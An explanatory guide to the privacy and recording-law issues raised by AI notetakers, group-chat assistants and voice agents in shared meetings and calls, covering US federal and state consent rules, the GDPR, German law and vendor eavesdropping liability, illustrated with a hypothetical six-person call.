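# Keeping participants informed when an AI joins a meeting, group chat or call

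## What an AI in a shared conversation captures and who is affected

AI notetakers are programs or devices that record a conversation, transcribe it and write a summary. Related software processes messages in group chats and sometimes replies, and on calls it speaks. Usually one person, the account holder, connects the AI to the conversation through their account or settings. This is often the meeting's host, but it can be a guest. The software also processes the words of the other participants, who haven't installed it and may not have agreed to it.

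An AI notetaker can deliver a recap and a to-do list seconds after an hour-long video conference, according to the Associated Press report *AI notetakers promise easy meeting recaps, but some professionals question their use* (Bussewitz, 2026). Bussewitz also found professionals who avoid the tools, mainly because they do not know where the data ends up or how long it stays there. Amy Dufrane, who runs the human resources training body HRCI, thinks companies should not use the tools at all.

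### What other people can see

A notetaker bot is outside software that joins a video meeting as a separate attendee and receives the same audio as everyone else. Other people can find it in the participant list, often under a name that marks it as an AI notetaker. People who don't check the list may miss it, and people who dial in by phone can't see the list. Some bots also join without anyone starting them each time. In a US lawsuit against the notetaking company Otter.ai, the plaintiffs allege that its assistant joins Zoom, Microsoft Teams and Google Meet calls automatically, according to *The First Major AI Meeting Assistant Lawsuit* (2026), an account of the case by the law firm ZwillGen.

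A built-in assistant is part of the meeting platform, so no extra attendee appears and the platform's designers decide what people see. According to Zoom's *User Transparency and Notice*, a sparkle icon lights up in the corner of the Zoom window when the AI is summarising the meeting or answering questions about it, and hovering over the icon shows which features are on. Google notifies everyone in a Meet call and puts a pencil icon on every screen. The signs are less noticeable when the assistant works for one person. Zoom's My Notes is a private notetaker that any participant can run, and the sparkle icon does not cover it. Participants get a banner about transcription instead. If they previously told Zoom not to show the banner again, they have to notice a small transcription icon or a pencil beside someone's name.

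Two people in the same meeting may also see different things. In Teams, participants can follow the live notes of Facilitator, Microsoft's meeting assistant, unless they are from outside the organisation. IT staff at USC warn in their Zoom instructions that an AI summary set to start automatically will begin as soon as anyone opens the meeting, even if the host isn't there.

Device-side capture leaves the least trace because the software records from one participant's own microphone and speakers and doesn't have to join the meeting. Granola is a popular app of this kind, and its *Security, Privacy & Data FAQs* state that other participants will see no additional attendee. In Platformer's *This AI notetaker won't sell surveillance to your boss*, chief executive Chris Pedregal said he wanted the app to work everywhere, including Slack calls and in-person meetings, and that only the computer's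 own audio allows this. He conceded that by default nobody else knows the app is running, and he blamed the meeting platforms for giving outside apps no way to ask everyone present for consent. Granola now offers a watermark on the user's video feed and, on Macs, an automatic message to participants, but the user has to turn these on.

In a group chat, the AI processes typed messages. OpenAI trained ChatGPT to follow the whole conversation in its group chats and choose when to reply, so it also processed messages that people meant only for each other. OpenAI is phasing out the feature and has allowed no new group chats since July 9, 2026. Workplace products still offer group chats with AI, and Zoom shows the words "AI agents present" above the message box of a chat channel that contains an agent. An assistant in a group chat may work for only one member. *MuPPET* (2026), a test of how well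 assistants keep secrets in group conversations, includes simulated workplace chats in which the AI posts on behalf of one employee, under a label that includes the employee's name.

A voice agent is an AI that listens and speaks on a call. The research prototype in *Jarvis* (2026) joins Zoom discussions under its own name in the participant list, with a video tile that shows what it is doing. An ordinary phone call has neither, so the person at the other end depends on somebody, or the agent itself, to say that an AI is on the call.

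### From speech to stored record

A notetaker bot sends the conversation's audio to its vendor's servers for as long as it stays connected. With a built-in assistant, the audio already passes through the video platform's servers, so the main change is how the platform uses it. Zoom sends audio from meetings and telephones to the same speech recognition service, so callers who see no icons can still end up in the transcript. Granola describes its app as running "locally on your device", but the audio still leaves the device, since the company promises to delete it from its own systems and from third-party services after transcription.

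An AI in a meeting can capture more than voices. Zoom's summary can draw on the in-meeting chat and on text that software reads off the screen, and the plaintiffs suing Otter allege that its bot takes screenshots.

Speech recognition then turns the sound into text. Thorin Klosowski of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Bussewitz that text is cheaper to store than video and much easier to search. Anyone with the transcript of an hour-long conversation can look up a name without replaying the recording. Group chats skip this step because the messages are already text, and each carries its sender's name.

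For speech, the software still has to work out who said what. Online meetings can make this easy, because the platform may keep each participant's audio as a separate stream. It is harder when several people share one microphone, or when the recording is made from someone's speakers and the remote voices arrive mixed together. The software must then tell speakers apart by the sound of their voices. Chris Pluymers, a Michigan lawyer, told Bussewitz that many notetakers do this with voiceprints, numerical profiles that can identify a speaker, even when the transcript labels people only as "Speaker 1" and "Speaker 2".

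A voice profile that is used to separate two speakers in one recording and then deleted is much less serious than one that a vendor keeps and compares with later meetings. The Otter plaintiffs allege that Otter recognises speakers across meetings. Teams can do this too, but only for people who opt in. According to Microsoft's *Overview and configuration of voice and face enrollment*, the software can then build a voice profile from what they say over a couple of meetings. Microsoft deletes the profile immediately if the person opts out, and after a year if it isn't used.

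A language model then summarizes the transcript. The model may belong to another company, which then also receives the content. Zoom's terms forbid its outside model providers to keep customer content, with narrow exceptions for safety purposes such as reporting child abuse material. Zoom account administrators can also have the summary made from temporary text, so that no transcript is kept.

Google saves the finished notes in the meeting organiser's Drive, while Microsoft puts Facilitator's notes in the OneDrive of whoever started Facilitator. Granola deletes the audio but keeps notes and transcripts indefinitely unless the user or an administrator sets a limit. Otter's *Data retention policy* lets it keep personal information "for as long as necessary" for its purposes, and the plaintiffs complain that one of those purposes, training its AI, has no natural end. Danielle Kays, a lawyer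 who advises businesses on privacy, told Bussewitz that data about a meeting can stay with the vendor even after the content is deleted.

The record can spread from the account to people who were never in the conversation. A Google Meet host can send the notes to everyone on the calendar invitation, only to those invited from inside the organisation, or only to the hosts. A colleague who skipped the meeting may therefore receive the notes, while someone who joined through a forwarded link does not.

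Some vendors also use the material to improve their own models. Zoom says in *AI Companion Security and Privacy* that it does not do this with customer audio, video or chat. Granola does so by default on its free and business plans, using anonymised data. Users can turn this off, but the company cannot promise that their earlier data was not used. Otter told users that it "de-identifies" audio before training on it. Allyn (2025) reported for NPR that plaintiffs suing Otter say the company has never publicly explained how. Granola also faces a class action, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg. The training control is in the account holder's settings, so the other speakers cannot change it.

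### Who it affects, and why one click is not enough

Most research on AI assistants is about one user and one machine. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 58 studies of assistants that involve other people. It uses "non-user" for someone who does not operate the assistant but is involved anyway, either because its sensors pick them up or because they appear in someone else's data. The other people in a meeting with an AI notetaker are in the first group. Of the 118 risks drawn from the studies, 52 concerned information crossing from one person's sphere into another's, by far the largest group. These figures count the risks researchers have written about, so they do not show how often such things happen.

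The host and the account holder can be different people with different powers. In Zoom, participants can ask the host to switch off the AI features, stop a transcription or delete what the AI has produced, but the host decides. Google lets anyone from the host's organisation stop the notes unless the host has restricted this, but outside guests can't stop them.

Participants without an account have no settings page and little reason to have read the vendor's privacy policy. Late arrivals miss whatever the account holder said about the AI at the start. They may also learn more than latecomers used to, since Google's "Summary so far" shows them what others said before anyone knew they were coming. People who leave early can no longer see the roster, but their words stay in the record, and later remarks about them may be added to it. People who are only discussed are affected too. Facilitator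 tags absent participants in the Teams meeting chat after several mentions, so they may at least learn that their names came up.

The account holder's click is an agreement with the vendor and does not give consent for a colleague, who may not know the AI is there. Their interests also differ, since the account holder gets the notes and controls them, while the colleague becomes the subject of a record that someone else can keep, share or lose. Granola makes its users responsible for obtaining consent and, according to the plaintiffs, Otter leaves this to its customers too, but the software runs whether or not anyone asks.

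An AI assistant that announces itself clearly and keeps only a short summary is somewhat like a person taking notes, which people have always done without permission. The comparison is much weaker for an unseen app that stores a searchable transcript indefinitely, because handwritten notes are partial, usually stay with the writer, and are taken where everyone in the room can see. Pedregal expects transcription to become the default in work meetings, with people asking for it to stop. If he is right, silence will come closer to agreement, but only from people who can tell that the AI is on. Whether one participant's consent is legally enough depends on where the participants are.

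Contextual integrity, a theory of privacy developed by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, helps explain what goes wrong. It holds that every setting has norms about who may share what information, about whom, with whom and on what terms, and that sharing is proper when it fits those norms. For example, a patient can properly share a diagnosis with a doctor, but it would be improper for the doctor to pass it to the patient's employer. If a manager tells five colleagues in a meeting that an absent team member is ill, that may fit the meeting's norms. But if a notetaker is running, the same sentence also goes to a vendor, into a file and perhaps to invitees who never came, so the information reaches different people on different terms. Recording can still be proper under this theory. In *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026), a study of what people tell AI assistants about their disabilities,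 the interviewer recorded every session and confirmed consent both before and after the recording began, so the recording fitted the setting.

### An example call

The following hypothetical call includes most of these people. Ana, who is both host and account holder, runs a video meeting from Texas, and her notetaker bot joins at the start.

| Person | Where | How they take part | Minutes present |
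|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Texas | Host; the bot is hers | 0–55 |
| Ben | California | Video | 0–45 |
| Chloe | Illinois | Video | 0–70 |
| Dieter | Germany | Video | 0–70 |
| Eve | Florida | Phone | 0–70 |
| Farid | New York | Video, joins late | 20–70 |

Eve, on the phone, can't see the roster or any icon. Farid joins after the bot has already captured twenty minutes of talk. Ben leaves at minute 45, and Ana leaves ten minutes later without removing the bot. It keeps recording for her while Chloe, Dieter, Eve and Farid talk for another fifteen minutes.

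## Whose permission recording law requires

Whether Ana's own consent is enough to record her call depends mostly on where the other people are. US federal law requires consent from only one participant, who can be the person making the recording. About a dozen states require it from everyone, at least for some conversations. Under European law, an organisation that records people needs a legal ground for handling their data and must tell them what it is doing, whether or not it asks for their consent. Germany also makes it a crime to record someone's private speech without authority.

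### US federal law

The Wiretap Act of 1968 makes it a crime to intentionally use a device to intercept a phone call, a private face-to-face conversation or an electronic message. The most important exception for meetings is paragraph (2)(d) of the U.S. Code's *Interception and disclosure of wire, oral, or electronic communications prohibited* (2023), which allows a private person to intercept a communication if they take part in it or if a participant has consented beforehand. Lawyers call this one-party consent. Under federal law, Ana may record her own meeting without telling anyone.

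A violation carries up to five years in prison, and victims can also sue. According to *Privacy* (2012), the Congressional Research Service's guide to the Act, they may recover the greatest of their actual losses, $100 for each day of the violation, or $10,000.

The consent has to come from someone in the conversation. The Congressional Research Service notes that a telephone subscriber cannot consent for other people who use the phone, because the Act protects the privacy of those who are talking. By the same reasoning, a company doesn't become a party to every meeting on its Zoom account. This is a problem when an administrator sets AI features to start automatically, because nobody in the meeting may have chosen them. The company then has to show that at least one participant knew about the AI and carried on.

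One-party consent also fails under the crime-tort exception, which applies if someone intercepts the conversation "for the purpose of committing any criminal or tortious act". A tort is a civil wrong, such as invading someone's privacy. The exception depends on what the recorder intends to do with the recording. A man who records a call to blackmail the other speaker loses the protection of his own consent. Someone who records a call to take accurate notes keeps that protection, even if the recording breaks a state law, because the purpose was lawful. Congress also used to exclude recordings made for "injurious" purposes, but it dropped that word in 1986, partly out of concern for free speech, so recording somebody merely to embarrass them does not trigger the exception.

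The plaintiffs suing Otter rely on this exception because the account holder's consent would otherwise defeat their federal claim. According to Morrison Foerster's *Wiretapping Theories Reach AI Notetakers*, they argue that Otter captured conversations to commit two torts: intruding on people's private affairs, and taking their conversational data to train its speech recognition for profit. Companies facing such claims usually argue that their purpose was to make money, and courts have split on that defense in website-tracking cases. The plaintiffs' argument targets the vendor, so a person who only wants a summary of the meeting faces much less risk from it.

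### California

States can have stricter recording laws than the federal government, and AI vendors' lawyers worry most about California's. Three sections of the state's Invasion of Privacy Act of 1967 are relevant to AI in conversations. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 690 (Caballero)* (2026), an analysis for legislators, quotes the first two and describes how courts have interpreted them.

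Section 631, the wiretapping provision, forbids anyone to read or try to learn the contents of a communication "while the same is in transit" without the consent of all parties. California courts generally hold that a participant can't wiretap their own conversation, so the likely defendant is the outside company whose software is listening. But the section also punishes anyone who "aids, agrees with, employs, or conspires with" the wiretapper, so a plaintiff can also use it against the account holder who brought the software in. Whether a notetaking vendor counts as an outsider is disputed, as the next section discusses.

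Section 632 prohibits anyone, including a participant, from using a recording device to eavesdrop on or record a confidential communication, in person or by phone, unless every party consents. A conversation is confidential if the circumstances reasonably suggest that any party wants to keep it among the parties. It isn't confidential if the parties "may reasonably expect that the communication may be overheard or recorded". The subject doesn't have to be secret, so a routine budget meeting can qualify. An open webinar with hundreds of guests is probably not confidential.

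A clear notice at the start supports an argument that the person agreed to be recorded. Under that definition, it also weakens the claim that the conversation was confidential, because a person who knows that an AI is transcribing can hardly expect that nobody is recording. Typed messages get less protection under this section. Courts generally presume that emails, texts and chat messages aren't confidential, because they are written records that any recipient can pass on.

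The California Penal Code's *Section 632.7* (2023) has no confidentiality requirement. It lists the types of call it covers, all of which have a mobile or cordless phone on at least one end. A lower court had held that only outsiders could break this section, but the California Supreme Court reversed that ruling in *Smith v. LoanMe*. The law firm Paul Hastings reports that the court held the text is "most naturally read as prohibiting both parties and nonparties". The section clearly covers a call between two mobiles. A video meeting between laptops doesn't match any type of call on the list, and it is less clear whether the section applies when a colleague joins that meeting by mobile.

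These sections carry a large financial risk because a person can sue for $5,000 per violation or three times their actual losses, whichever is greater, even if they lost nothing. If a bot records a Californian's weekly meeting fifty times in a year, and each meeting is one violation, that person could claim $250,000. California's *Penal Code section 632* also makes a violation a crime, with a fine of up to $2,500 per violation and up to a year in county jail, or a term in state prison.

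The same Act has frustrated judges, who must apply its 1967 wording to software. In a 2025 case about website tracking, the federal judge Vince Chhabria wrote that the Act's language "is a total mess" and urged the legislature to start again.

California's Senate Bill 690, introduced in February 2025, would have exempted anything with a "commercial business purpose" from all three sections. The Assembly committee pointed out that the exemption would apply not only to websites but to any confidential conversation recorded for a business reason. Most AI notetaking at work would have qualified. Goodwin's *California Curbs CIPA “Pen Register” Suits* (2026) recounts that the Senate passed the bill 35–0, that it stalled in the Assembly, and that the committee narrowed it in July 2026 to section 638.51, which covers pen registers. These log who contacted whom but not what they said.

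Governor Gavin Newsom signed the narrow version on September 30, 2026. From January 1, 2027, only the state Attorney General can sue a private company for using a pen register on a website or app, and the change also applies to pending suits from the previous two years. The change does not affect AI notetakers, and WilmerHale's *CIPA Reform Signed Into Law* (2026) confirms that people can still sue over confidential conversations recorded without everyone's consent.

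More changes to the Act are possible. In his signing letter, Newsom complained of other "decades-old statutes" in it that aggressive litigants can abuse, and Pan, Kiefer and Landis (2026), in *Newsom Signs SB 690 as Privacy Plaintiffs Shift to New Theories*, take him to mean the wiretapping section. Goodwin, writing just before Newsom signed the bill, thought companies should not expect further relief, given the bill's laborious history.

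### Florida and Illinois

Florida copied the structure of the federal Act but changed the number of people who must agree. Its statute, as published by the Florida Senate, makes interception lawful "when all of the parties to the communication have given prior consent". Because consent must come before the recording, announcing an AI tool ten minutes into a call does not cover the first ten minutes. *Intercepts of Communication (Wiretap)*, a page by criminal defence lawyers in Tampa, describes secret recording as a felony with up to five years in prison and puts the minimum civil damages at $1,000.

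Illinois's old eavesdropping law made it a crime to record almost any conversation without everyone's consent, even a loud one in public, until the state's supreme court struck it down in 2014. The replacement covers only private conversations recorded "in a surreptitious manner", which the statute defines in terms of stealth, deception or concealment. A participant who secretly records a private conversation still needs the consent of all the others. Someone who records openly doesn't commit the offence, even if another participant would rather they stopped. So recording a private meeting with a visible bot can be lawful in Illinois, while secretly recording the same meeting on a participant's device could be a crime.

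Illinois also has a Biometric Information Privacy Act, passed in 2008, which covers voiceprints. Collecting them openly is not enough to comply. Before a private company collects a voiceprint, it must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and get a written release. An electronic signature has been enough since 2024, and an employer may make signing a condition of employment. The company must also publish a deletion schedule and destroy the data once the purpose for collecting it has been met or within three years of the company's last dealings with the person, whichever comes first. Damages are $1,000 for a careless violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. Since the 2024 amendment, a person can recover only once for repeated collection by the same method.

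The Act matters when software turns a voice into a profile, but it doesn't apply to an ordinary recording or transcript. It doesn't define "voiceprint", so a vendor that deletes the profile after one recording can more easily argue that it isn't covered than one that keeps the profile. According to the law firm Baker Botts, the Otter complaint includes a claim under this Act. Making the bot visible is not a defence to such a claim. Somebody has to get a signature, or the account holder has to use a product that doesn't build voiceprints.

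### Which other states need everyone's agreement

Lists of the states that require all-party consent, also called two-party consent, differ. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Introduction to the Reporter's Recording Guide*, written for journalists, has one of the more careful lists, with about eleven such states and several more whose rules depend on the type of conversation. A chart by the law firm SP Legal Advisors (2026) lists nine strict states and seven "qualified" ones, and explains why the familiar list of twelve is only a rule of thumb. The table follows the Reporters Committee's grouping and notes the doubts raised in the chart.

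| When everyone must agree | States | Complications |
|---|---|---|
| Phone calls and in-person conversations | California, Florida, Illinois, Maryland, Montana, New Hampshire, Pennsylvania, Washington | California's main rule covers only confidential conversations; Illinois's covers only secret recording of private ones |
| Both, but with legal doubt | Delaware, Massachusetts, Michigan | Delaware and Michigan: statutes and court decisions diverge. Massachusetts: the offence depends on secrecy |
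| Phone calls only | Connecticut, Nevada | Connecticut's civil and criminal rules differ |
| In-person conversations only | Missouri, Oregon | |
| Only in especially private places | Hawaii, Maine | |

Delaware's law is unclear because its privacy law requires everyone's consent, while its wiretapping law lets a participant record without the others' consent. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *In-person conversations* advises following the stricter one. In Michigan, it is unclear whether the all-party rule applies to participants or only to outsiders. SP Legal Advisors also puts New Mexico among the qualified states, although many lists leave it out. Vermont has no recording statute, so only federal law applies there.

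The states in the first row don't all have the same rule. Oxford University Press' *States That Require Consent of All Parties for Taping*, a textbook page, contrasts Maryland, which requires everyone's consent to tape a conversation, with California, where one party can record a conversation in a public place if nobody there would expect confidentiality. The distinction between "phone" and "in person" is also hard to apply to video meetings. A remote call is normally closer to the phone rule, but if three people share a conference room and two dial in, one recording captures both kinds of conversation.

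### Calls that cross state lines

The leading case on interstate recording is the California Supreme Court's *Kearney v. Salomon Smith Barney* (2006). Staff at a brokerage firm's Atlanta office had recorded phone calls with clients in California without telling them, which Georgia law allows. The trial court and the court of appeal ruled for the firm, but the supreme court unanimously reversed. Chief Justice Ronald George, quoted by the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, reasoned that California's recording law exists "to protect the privacy of the people of this state", and that this purpose supports applying it to someone outside California who records a speaker inside the state.

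The court weighed how much each state would lose if the other's law applied. Georgia would lose little, because companies there could still record if they told Californian clients first. California would lose a great deal, because any company could avoid its law by recording from another state. But the court refused to award damages for past calls, because the firm had relied on Georgia law. Sager and Wickers (2006) report in *California Supreme Court Applies Electronic-Recording Statute* that the clients got protection against further secret recording but no money. The court added that companies were now on notice and that future secret recordings could bring the full civil penalties.

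*Kearney* doesn't bind courts in other states. Some apply the law of the place where the recording device is, and others the law of the place where the person speaking is. The Reporters Committee gives the example of a reporter in Virginia, a one-party state, who records someone in Maryland. Virginia law allows it, but the person in Maryland may be able to sue under Maryland law, and can choose the more favourable court. The committee advises journalists to assume that the stricter law applies.

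AI notetakers make the device's location even less useful as a guide. Ana is in Texas, but her bot may run on a server in Virginia and send text to a language model in Oregon, and she is unlikely to know where either is. A plaintiff may also try to use the law of a state where she doesn't live. *The Wave Continues to Build* (Saladrigas, Farley and Lewis, 2026) reports that in July 2026 a Florida woman sued Granola in a federal court in California, under California's statute and federal law, because another participant's copy of the app had allegedly recorded her on Teams or Zoom.

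### When staying on the call counts as agreement

People can consent to being recorded without signing anything or saying yes. Under federal law, consent can be implied, and the Congressional Research Service gives the example of someone who uses another person's phone after hearing that its owner records the calls. The Reporters Committee extends this to recording in general, saying the law presumes that people agree if they hear a warning and keep talking. Similarly, under *Kearney*, a business doesn't violate California's section 632 if it clearly tells everyone at the start of a call that it intends to record.

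This is why it matters so much whether the notice reached each person. An icon in the corner of a Zoom window is some evidence that Ben knew about the AI, but it is no evidence that Eve, who is on the phone, knew. A person who stays on a call because their manager is running it doesn't have much choice, but American courts are fairly tolerant of that as long as the consent wasn't coerced.

The notice also has to cover what the software does. In *Shah v. Fandom*, a 2024 case about website trackers that the Assembly committee discusses, a federal court held that people who disclose their internet address to a website haven't necessarily agreed to disclose it to other companies through that site. By the same reasoning, someone who hears "I'm taking notes with AI" could argue that they agreed to notes but not to an outside company keeping the recording or training its models on it.

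For these reasons, lawyers advise against relying on implied consent when explicit consent is easy to get. The Reporters Committee recommends recording the person's spoken agreement, and Bloomberg Government's *AI Notetaking Poses Wiretapping, Discovery, and Ethical Pitfalls* says getting everyone's affirmative consent is the safest course while the Otter case is pending.

### Live transcription without saved audio

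Some products delete the audio as soon as they have transcribed it, and others never save it. Vendors sometimes present this as a way to satisfy recording law. It is good privacy practice but a weak legal defence in the United States.

The federal Act can apply even when nothing is recorded. The U.S. Code defines "intercept" as the "aural or other acquisition of the contents" of a communication, and software that converts speech to text acquires those contents. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Definition—"Intercept"*, an archived manual for prosecutors, limits interception to acquiring a communication while it is taking place, as a live transcription tool does. Someone who uploads an old recording to a transcription service isn't intercepting anything new, although disclosing a recording that they know to be illegal is a separate offence.

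Whether California law covers an AI that saves no recording depends on the section. Section 631 is about learning the contents of a message in transit, so not saving a file is no defense. Section 632 covers both recording and eavesdropping with a "recording device", and a stored transcript looks very much like a record. It is less clear how Section 632 applies to a system that holds text for a few seconds, writes a three-line summary and deletes the rest. Section 632.7 is even harder to apply, because it requires someone to "intentionally" record the call. *Thompson v. SoundHound AI* may test that. According to Saladrigas and colleagues, the complaint alleges that a woman who rang restaurants reached an AI ordering system that transcribed her in real time before any human greeting.

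Illinois's eavesdropping law covers using a device to overhear, transmit or record a private conversation, so deleting the audio makes little difference there either.

### New state laws about AI notetakers

Most recording law is decades old, and legislators have only begun to write rules for AI transcription. Since August 1, 2026, Louisiana has required healthcare providers to tell patients aloud before recording a visit for AI transcription. Arnall Golden Gregory's *Louisiana Requires Verbal Disclosure Before AI-Assisted Recording of Patient Encounters* says the law requires disclosure, not consent, but advises clinics to plan for patients who object. In Rhode Island, a similar bill on telling patients that AI is documenting their visit had passed the House by April, according to JD Supra's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026).

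A New York bill would prohibit AI transcripts of video conferences unless there is a conspicuous disclosure during the meeting. It has been in a Senate committee since January 7, 2026, according to FastDemocracy's tracking page, *S 8459*. It would take effect 30 days after signature, according to BillTrack50's summary.

Louisiana and New York aren't on the usual lists of all-party states, so these measures would add a duty to tell people where one participant's consent is otherwise enough. They would give less protection than California law already does, but a duty to disclose is simpler to follow than a rule that depends on whether a conversation was confidential or a phone was cordless.

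### Europe

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers recordings and transcripts of identifiable people, and summaries that name them. It does not apply to purely personal activities, such as a call among friends. At work it places the main duties on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. For a company meeting, that is normally the company whose employee switched the AI on. The vendor is usually a processor acting on the company's instructions, but a vendor that trains its own models on the conversation is likely to be a controller for that use.

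Under the GDPR, the controller first needs one of the six lawful bases in Article 6. Consent is one of them, but the standard is stricter than in American recording law. Consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and the person can withdraw it at any time. The regulation's preamble rules out consent by silence or inactivity, so staying on the line after hearing a warning isn't enough, though it counts as implied consent in much of the United States.

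In its 2020 guidelines on consent, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, concluded that employees can rarely refuse their employer without fearing the consequences, so consent should not be the basis for most data processing at work. German law is slightly more flexible and lets employees consent where they gain an advantage or share the employer's interest. Notes that everyone in the meeting can use might qualify. Workers have less reason to agree if their manager receives a searchable transcript of everything they say.

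Employers therefore tend to rely on legitimate interests instead. The company must have a real reason to record, must need the data for that reason, and must check that the interests of the people in the meeting don't outweigh its own. Need is the hardest of these to show. If a colleague could write up the decisions in ten minutes, a full transcript kept for years is hard to justify, while a short summary with no stored audio is much easier. People can also object, and the company must then stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue. Voiceprints used to identify speakers face a stricter test under Article 9, which in practice usually means explicit consent.

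Whatever its legal basis, the company must inform people. When it collects data from them directly, as in a meeting, Article 13 of the GDPR requires it to do so at the time of collection. The required information includes who the controller is, the purpose and legal basis, who will receive the data, whether it leaves the EU, how long the company will keep it and what rights people have. A banner saying "this meeting is being transcribed" falls well short of this requirement unless it links to the rest of the information.

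Article 14 covers people whose data comes from somebody else. If a notetaker captures a remark about an absent colleague's illness, the company now holds a written record of that colleague's health. It must normally inform the colleague within a month, or earlier if it contacts them or passes the data on, though there are exceptions, such as when informing someone would take disproportionate effort. The company also needs a special justification for health data. The simplest way to comply is to keep the AI off during that part of the meeting.

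The board's 2021 guidelines on voice assistants, such as smart speakers, apply similar reasoning to people who never signed up. They expect the provider to inform registered users, other users and people the device picks up by accident. The colleagues of someone with a notetaker account are in much the same position as the people who never signed up.

In Germany, it is also a crime to make an audio recording of another person's words without authority if they were not spoken publicly. Section 201 of the Criminal Code sets a penalty of up to three years in prison or a fine. It applies to participants in the conversation, so there is no equivalent of one-party consent. Using such a recording or giving it to someone else is also an offence. Prosecutors generally act only if the victim files a complaint. Recording with consent is not an offence, and for this offence German lawyers usually accept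 that a person who knows about a recording and keeps talking has consented. An employee's consent therefore protects the recorder from prosecution without giving the employer a valid basis under the GDPR.

The German offence in section 201 requires a recording on a sound carrier, so it is less clear there than in the United States whether the law covers live transcription. A tool that writes text directly and never stores sound may fall outside section 201, but one that saves audio for a minute before deleting it probably doesn't. Few account holders know which kind they have. The GDPR applies to both kinds.

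### The example call, person by person

Suppose Ana says nothing at the start. Her bot is in the participant list under a name that identifies it as a notetaker, and she assumes that is enough.

Texas and federal law both require only one participant's consent, and Ana has given hers. Farid is in New York, which also has a one-party rule, so his location adds no further requirement while she is on the call. If the two of them were alone on the call, Ana could legally record without telling Farid, though he might think less of her for it.

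Ben is in California. A video meeting of six people is probably confidential under section 632, and under *Kearney*, being in Texas may not protect Ana, especially if Ben is a client. Her best argument is that he could see the bot. He would answer that he was looking at the speakers and never opened the participant list. If a court believes him, he can claim $5,000 without showing any harm. Leaving at minute 45 doesn't affect his claim, since the recording of his voice already exists.

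Chloe, in Illinois, has two possible complaints. The first, under the eavesdropping law, may be weak because a labelled bot in plain view isn't obviously surreptitious. It would be much stronger if Ana were using device-side capture. The second is under the Biometric Information Privacy Act. If the vendor builds a voiceprint of Chloe, it needs her written release first, even if the bot is visible. Ana's company probably needs one too if it collects the data. They may reply that the Act applies only to conduct that takes place mainly in Illinois, and the servers could be anywhere.

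Eve joined by phone from Florida, which requires the consent of all parties before recording starts. She has seen no bot, icon or banner, so nothing supports the argument that she consented by staying on. She has the strongest claim against Ana of anyone on the call, though one spoken sentence about the recording at the start would have removed most of it.

The law is least certain for Dieter, who is in Germany. The GDPR probably applies if a German office of Ana's company is involved in the meeting, or if the company is offering him goods or services. In that case, he should have received the Article 13 information when the bot started. If he is only a friendly contact at another firm, the GDPR may not apply to an American company. Section 201 would clearly apply if Dieter were recording the others from Germany without their agreement, but it is arguable whether it applies to a recording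 Ana makes from Texas. Dieter's employer may also have rules, or an agreement with its works council, that forbid him to join meetings with such a bot.

When Ana leaves at minute 55, the federal rule no longer protects her. She is no longer a party to the conversation between Chloe, Dieter, Eve and Farid, and her consent covered only a meeting that she was in. Unless one of those four agreed, the bot is now intercepting their conversation without any participant's consent. This is true even in one-party states, because the federal Act applies everywhere. Ana could say that she forgot about the bot, which matters because the crime requires intent, but she switched it on deliberately and the vendor's system kept working as designed. She would have been in a better position if she had told everyone about the recording at the start, because the others could then have agreed to it for the whole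 call. Removing the bot when she left would have been safer still.

The practical approach is for Ana to follow the strictest of the participants' laws for everyone. The bot receives one mixed conversation, so it can't apply Texas law to her sentences and Florida law to Eve's replies. Ana may also not know where people are. Farid could be travelling through Pennsylvania, and a California area code doesn't prove that its owner is in California.

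For this call, that means telling everyone before the bot starts, aloud because of Eve, and getting a clear yes from each person. Ana would name the product, explain its purpose, say who will get the notes, and link to the fuller information that Dieter may be entitled to. She would tell Farid the same when he arrives, before he says anything of substance. She would switch off speaker recognition unless Chloe has signed a release. If Dieter works for Ana's company, the company would also need to settle its lawful basis beforehand, because his consent may carry little legal weight.

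Asking every participant for permission to record is more than the law requires for many calls. Colleagues who are all in Texas, for example, don't need everyone's permission, so a company that always asks will sometimes be asking people who have no legal right to refuse. But asking takes perhaps thirty seconds at the start of a meeting, while working out which state each participant is in takes longer and has to be repeated whenever someone joins.

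## When the AI's vendor counts as an eavesdropper

In the example call, Ben could sue both Ana, for recording him, and the company that makes her notetaker. California's section 631 is aimed at outsiders, and the vendor looks like one, since it never spoke in the meeting and had no dealings with Ben. Its lawyers would argue that it only supplies Ana's tool, which is no more an eavesdropper than a tape recorder on her desk. The outcome of most suits over AI notetakers and AI phone systems depends on which description the court accepts.

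Ana needs Ben's consent whether or not the vendor counts as an outsider, but if a court rules that it does, she could face a second claim for helping it eavesdrop.

### The extension test and the capability test

Judges still rely on two California cases decades older than AI notetakers. In *Rogers v. Ulrich* (1975), a man taped his own phone call and later played the tape to other people. The court found no wiretapping, because each person on a call knows the other is listening. In *Ribas v. Clark* (1985), a woman asked someone to listen in secretly while she spoke to her ex-husband on the phone. The California Supreme Court let the ex-husband's claim proceed. It distinguished between repeating a conversation afterwards and letting an unannounced listener hear it live, "whether that auditor be a person or mechanical device".

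An AI notetaker resembles a tape recorder because the account holder switches it on, but it also resembles the listener in *Ribas* because a company receives the conversation live. In *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* (2025), a ruling on an AI that takes pizza orders, Judge Susan Illston of the US District Court for the Northern District of California described how courts have divided over such services.

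The extension test treats a vendor as part of its customer unless the vendor uses the data for itself. The usual example is *Graham v. Noom* (2021), in which FullStory's software let Noom replay visitors' keystrokes and clicks on its website. FullStory stored the recordings and let Noom analyse them, and the plaintiffs did not allege that FullStory did anything else with them. The court compared the software to the tape recorder in *Rogers* and held that FullStory was an extension of Noom.

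Under the capability test, a vendor counts as an eavesdropper if it is able to use the data for itself, even if it never does. The judge in *Javier v. Assurance IQ* (2023), which concerned similar software, adopted this test for two reasons. First, Section 631 has a separate clause that punishes using information from a wiretap, and that clause would be redundant if a vendor became a wiretapper only by using the information. Second, the judge noted that the court in *Ribas* never asked what the secret listener meant to do with what he heard.

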